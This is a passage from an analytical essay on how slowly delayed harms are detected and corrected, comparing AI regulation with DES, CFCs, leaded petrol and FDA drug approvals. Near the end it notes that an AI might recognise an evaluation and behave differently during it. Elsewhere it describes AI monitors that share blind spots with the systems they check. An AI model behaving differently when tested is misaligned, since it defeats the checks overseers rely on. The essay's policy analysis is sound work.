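Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as long. If five AI systems each caused a fifth of the increase, detecting the effect of any one of them from national totals would take 625 years. Meanwhile, each supplier could point out that there was no good evidence against its own system.

Better records would reveal delayed harm sooner. If the courts recorded which AI had helped with each judgment, statisticians could compare reversal rates directly, though they would have to allow for judges using AI mainly in certain kinds of case. Bernardi and colleagues suggest activity logs for AI agents, which would serve a similar purpose elsewhere.

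People can sometimes respond to harm without knowing its cause. A hospital can treat infected patients without knowing where the pathogen came from, and a court system can hire more appeal judges without knowing why reversals are rising. But to withdraw a particular AI, people need to know whether it caused the harm, and a regulator who renews AI systems every few days has to decide whether to renew each one.

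### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they have evidence of that harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

Suppose a government agency installs an AI that would initially cost £1 million to replace, and that this cost doubles every year as experienced staff leave and other departments build their systems around the AI. Replacement would cost £8 million after three years and £16 million after four. If the agency can afford at most £10 million, it has to act within a little over three years. Evidence of harm that arrives in the fifth year would come too late, even though replacing the AI would still be technically possible.

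In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a related "evidence dilemma" for AI policy. Acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma because it produces evidence that can inform later policies. That should help people learn about problems sooner, but changing course still gets harder while they learn.

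Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. The agency could keep enough officials who can decide cases without AI, so that replacing the system stays affordable. It would have to pay these officials every year, before anyone could show that they were needed, and a finance minister looking for savings would probably cut the funding early.

### Harms that slow their own correction

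The condition D + R < T is hardest to meet when the harm itself lengthens the delays. Suppose a decline in a country's courts will become irreversible in ten years, and an inquiry and the reforms that follow would take four. The inquiry could then start as late as year six. But suppose each year of decline also adds half a year to this process, because fewer experienced lawyers are available to staff the inquiry and more officials ignore it. The inquiry would then have to start by year four, when the process would take six years. If the press is weakening too, the evidence that would prompt an inquiry will arrive later, even though the inquiry needs to start earlier.

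An epidemic can have a similar effect by making doctors and laboratory staff ill, but people usually still agree that it is happening. Institutional erosion can also weaken agreement about whether anything is wrong. In gradual disempowerment, people may see the problem clearly but no longer have enough influence to make anyone act on it.

AI could offset some of these delays by doing the monitoring. In its wider search, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged, far more than its staff could have read. But Bernardi and colleagues describe how institutions could come to depend on AI auditors because other AIs' work has become too hard for people to supervise alone. If the auditors share the blind spots of the systems they check, as the monitor in the PyPI case did, problems could go unnoticed for longer while people assume the monitoring is working.

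Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This requires an agency that is still independent and competent when it needs to act. Governments can make that more likely by giving some monitors separate funding and staff who don't rely on the AI they oversee. Independent monitors could still detect a decline after the courts or regulators have weakened, but someone with the power to correct it would have to listen to them.

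## What delayed harms from drugs, chemicals and pollutants show

Regulators have approved drugs and chemicals based on short tests for about a century, and have relied on correcting their decisions later when the tests missed harms. Supporters of short-horizon guarantees propose much the same for AI. Three cases show how long correction can take and which steps cause the delay.

| | Diethylstilbestrol (DES) | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Leaded petrol |
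|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Promoted for pregnancy from 1940 | Early 1930s | 1923 |
| First warning of the delayed harm | 1971 | 1974 | By 1925 |
| Main action | American warning, 1971 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | American limits from the 1970s; the last country stopped selling it in 2021 |
| Point of no return | Exposure before birth | Not reached for the ozone layer | Exposure in childhood |
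| Recovery | No way to undo the exposure | Expected in the 2060s or 2070s | Lead in blood fell within years; damage to children's brains can last for life |

### A drug that harmed the next generation

DES is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. Its makers and many doctors believed it prevented miscarriages. According to *Health risks and effects* (1983), a review for family doctors, it was most popular between 1948 and 1955. In 1953, a controlled trial of more than 1,600 women at the University of Chicago found that it didn't prevent miscarriages, but doctors kept prescribing it.

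*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, April 1971) described eight patients aged 15 to 22 with an extremely rare cancer. Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that "none of us had heard of it in young people." Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the 32 comparison patients' mothers had. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against using DES in pregnancy later that year.

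The response was quick once somebody noticed the harm, but it could protect only later pregnancies. Each daughter's exposure ended before she was born, and the first sign of harm came 15 to 22 years later. Doctors could still treat the cancer, though not always successfully. UChicago Medicine reports that patients' risk of death was still five times the usual level between the ages of 35 and 49, mainly because of late recurrences, and twice the usual level between 50 and 65.

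A six-month trial would not have found any of these cancers, even if it had enrolled every pregnant woman in America, because adding participants helps reveal rare side effects but not those that appear after the trial ends.

Herbst and his colleagues were also lucky that the cancer was so unusual. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed it, and young women hardly ever get it otherwise, so eight cases were enough to raise suspicion. Suppose DES had instead caused the same number of extra cases of a common disease, raising the risk from 10% to 10.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual statistical threshold, researchers would need to compare about 1.4 million exposed women with as many unexposed ones. The rise in overturned court judgments in the earlier example was hard to detect for the same reason.

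### Gases that passed the tests

Early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases. CFCs are neither, and in 1930 their inventor, Thomas Midgley, demonstrated this by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in aerosol cans and insulating foam. A verifier that checked whether the gas would poison or burn anyone would have approved CFCs, and the proof would have been correct.

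CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them down there, and over Antarctica the chlorine they release reacts with cloud particles, which lets it destroy the ozone that shields life from harmful solar radiation (NOAA, 2026). The early tests didn't cover the stratosphere because nobody had a reason to consider it.

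In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland used a model to give the first warning that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, 11 years before British researchers reported the hole over Antarctica. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to verify long-term effects. But the model left out the reactions on cloud particles, so although it correctly predicted depletion, it was badly wrong about the size and location of the losses and did not show how soon the worst would come.

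A NASA satellite had already recorded the low ozone levels. Its software flagged ozone readings below 180 Dobson units as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. A runtime monitor for AI could easily have the same fault. If its designers treat observations that contradict the world model as faulty data, the monitor will be least useful when the model is wrong.

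Governments then acted fast by the standards of international treaties, adopting the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after the report of the hole. By November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds much more slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by only about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) notes that old insulation and landfills still contain the banned chemicals.

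WMO's official estimate, from the 2022 international assessment, is that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. More recently, Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, cites NASA as saying that the Antarctic hole could recover by the 2070s if countries keep enforcing the treaty. On either date, recovery will come about 140 years after ozone-depleting chemicals were introduced, with more than 40 of those years before the first warning and about 80 or more after the treaty.

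Part of the delay comes from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, which the treaty exempts. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. The real emissions are high enough to slow the recovery, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that, together with space debris, they could postpone it by up to a decade. Nobody broke the treaty's rule, but the world model behind it was wrong for more than 30 years.

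Even a strong trend can be hard to see in yearly data. Cassella reports that the ozone hole's peak size in 2019 was the smallest since 1982, but in 2020 it was among the largest. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributes to unusual weather. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) separated the treaty's effect from natural variation with high statistical confidence, 38 years after governments signed the treaty.

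The ozone layer is still the best example of a harm being corrected late, but the correction worked because of conditions that many harms lack. The atmosphere gradually removes ozone-depleting chemicals once people stop releasing them, so the layer could slowly recover. The chemicals were also made by a small number of companies that could develop substitutes. Those substitutes caused delayed harm too. Many were hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and in 2016 countries agreed to reduce them as well.

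Monitoring remains incomplete. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed a gap between countries' reported emissions of one such gas, HFC-23, and the amount scientists observe in the air. The Ozone Secretariat records that the members couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

### A warning at the start

Unlike with DES, experts warned about the danger of leaded petrol almost at once. Oil companies began selling it in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly, though doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive, tetraethyl lead. Sales stopped for a time, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, where public health experts warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison people in cities.

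The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had about seven months to report. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure or much wider use might produce chronic disease that its short study couldn't detect, and recommended that the government keep investigating.

This was close to a short guarantee with a plan for renewal. The approval took effect, but the renewal largely didn't happen because the government never paid for the continuing research. For the next four decades, industry-funded scientists did most of the research on leaded petrol. American limits on lead in petrol began in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for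 cars, stopped in 2021.

Cutting lead use reduced average lead levels in Americans' blood by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. But lead can permanently damage a developing brain, so the reduction came too late to protect people who had already grown up exposed to it.

Detection and response must both finish before the point of no return, and the two cases failed this condition for different reasons. With DES, detection took about 30 years and the response took months. With leaded petrol, the warning took about two years and the response took 50 or more. A better monitor might have helped with DES but would have made little difference with leaded petrol. The committee's approval would have been safer if it had expired unless somebody produced the missing evidence, as a guaranteed-safe AI's permission to run would.

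### How often approved drugs run into trouble

Famous failures don't show how often short tests miss a problem, because drugs that turn out fine get less attention. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) therefore followed all 222 new types of drug that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years.

About a third of the drugs (32%) had at least one safety event after approval. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, lists 123 events:

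- 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label
- 59 safety communications from the FDA
- 3 withdrawals from the market

Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

Most of the trials that support approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, as The Hospitalist reported in its article on the findings. Both numbers limit what a trial can find. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 1,000 includes no case at all is

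0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 patients. Only a longer trial can find a harm that takes four years to appear, although some of the 4.2 years probably reflects rare harms that were present from the start and took more patients to detect.

Although about a third of the drugs had safety problems, only three of the 222 left the market for safety reasons. Most of the safety events were guidance to doctors on using a drug more carefully, and many of those drugs still did more good than harm. But 11.7 years isn't long enough to detect a harm like that of DES, so the 68% with no recorded safety problem may include drugs whose problems haven't emerged yet.

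Safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision. Reviewers may have missed things because they were short of time, or the most doubtful drugs may have taken longest to review. If time pressure was the cause, an AI system that needs renewal every few days could have the same problem, because its reviewers would constantly face deadlines.

### How many warnings turn out to be false

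Acting on early warnings would be a poor policy if most of them were wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected and examined 88 cases that critics of precautionary regulation had described as false alarms. Their study appeared in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies of hazards on which governments acted late. They judged that only four of the 88 were false alarms: the 1976 American swine flu vaccinations, saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. In most of the others, the risk had proved real, scientists hadn't settled the question, or the warning had never led to regulation.

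Their count refutes many particular claims of overreaction, but it is much weaker evidence about how often warnings in general are false. The 88 cases are those that critics chose to complain about, and most mistaken warnings are probably dropped without leaving a record. Deciding whether a risk was "real" also takes judgement, and readers more sceptical of precaution might classify some cases differently.

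A very low rate of false alarms wouldn't be entirely good news in any case. Suppose restricting a product costs 1 unit, and the harm it would prevent costs 50. Restriction is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above

1/50 = 2%

A regulator that followed this rule would restrict many products that later turn out to be harmless. If almost all of its restrictions prove justified, it is probably waiting for far more certainty than it should.

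False alarms can do serious damage. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. A rule that automatically shuts down an AI would do similar harm if a false alarm triggered it while a hospital or power grid depended on the AI.

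### What the regulators' tools buy

Long animal studies save time by using species with short lives. The standard cancer test gives rats a chemical for two years, which is most of a rat's life. Mice exposed to DES before birth develop similar cancers within two years, so a study of two generations of mice could have given a warning long before 1971. However, results in animals don't always apply to humans. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in male rats, and American products containing it carried a warning label from 1977 until 2000, by which time scientists had concluded that the mechanism didn't apply to humans. Institutional erosion has no equivalent test, because no country's history plays out in two years. The nearest substitute is a simulated society, which can include only the mechanisms its designers know about.

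Staged trials limit how many people a fast-acting danger can hurt. A company usually tests a drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a thousand or more. But stages protect people only from harms that appear before the next stage begins. If a drug kills after ten years and the trials take six, millions of patients may be taking it before the first volunteer dies. Similarly, releasing an AI gradually over six months doesn't protect people from harms that take longer than that to appear.

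Surveillance after approval finds rare harms by drawing on everyone who uses a product. Britain began collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Such reports speed up detection when a doctor has reason to connect the illness with the drug. A doctor who saw an 18-year-old with cancer in 1970 had no obvious reason to suspect a drug her mother had taken in 1951.

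Registries make it possible to trace a delayed harm to its source, though they can't make the harm appear sooner. Herbst and his colleagues set one up for cancers linked to DES, which is why researchers could still measure patients' risk of death up to the age of 65. A similar registry for AI would have to start before anyone knew which harms to look for. It would record which courts and agencies used which system and follow them for decades, even after they stopped using it.

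Conditional approval gives patients a drug earlier but with less certainty. The FDA's accelerated approvals often rest on surrogate endpoints, with further trials to follow. Brennan reports that drugs approved this way had more safety events than others. The European Union's version comes closest to a renewable window. Approval lasts one year, and the company has to apply for renewal every year while it gathers the missing evidence. Annual renewal avoids what happened with leaded petrol, where an approval with unanswered questions became permanent. But it works only if regulators are willing to refuse renewal, which gets harder as more patients depend on the drug.

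The remaining tool is the burden of proof. Under American drug law, a company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals, the government long had to show that a product was dangerous. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989 after ten years of preparation, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency hadn't adequately justified it. By then doctors had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer. Guaranteed-safe AI puts the burden on the producer, as drug law does. But no company can prove that a drug will do no harm in 30 years, so in practice regulators require it to pass a fixed list of tests, and each new kind of delayed harm has to happen at least once before they add it to the list. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), for example, covers how injecting particles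 into the stratosphere would affect ozone. Anyone checking an AI's geoengineering plan today would know to ask about ozone, largely because CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

### Where AI differs from a drug

A trial of 1,000 patients is informative because they all take the same substance, and patients next year will take it too. An AI might give 1,000 people 1,000 different pieces of advice, and its developer might replace it within months. Four years of good results would then be weak evidence about the version in use in the fifth year. The developer could replace the AI several times in the period drug regulators need to find a typical problem.

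An AI might also recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it, whereas DES had the same effect on a patient whether or not she was in a trial. The closest medical comparison is with bacteria, which evolve resistance to antibiotics, so regulators have to keep checking whether drugs that used to work still do.

Harms could be easier to trace for AI than they were for DES. Herbst's team depended on what mothers and their doctors could establish about prescriptions from 20 years earlier, while an AI's operator can keep an exact record of every output. Such a record helps identify what the AI did, but it is less useful for establishing the effects, since many people may have acted on the AI's advice in different ways.

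AI also differs from drugs and chemicals in how easily it can be withdrawn. A regulator can recall a drug from pharmacies, and the body clears most drugs within weeks. An operator can switch off an AI on its own servers even faster. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the copies are hard to recall, like the CFCs in old refrigerators, and people can also make more of them.

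The cases in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show that delayed harm is likely from any particular AI. Downing and colleagues' figures suggest that most approved products cause no disaster. But drug regulators could learn from one failure before the next. Thalidomide led to stricter laws, and doctors learned from DES that a drug could cause cancer in the next generation. Each drug harmed thousands of people but left regulators, hospitals and courts intact to apply the lesson. A pandemic might badly damage those institutions, and institutional erosion would damage them by definition.
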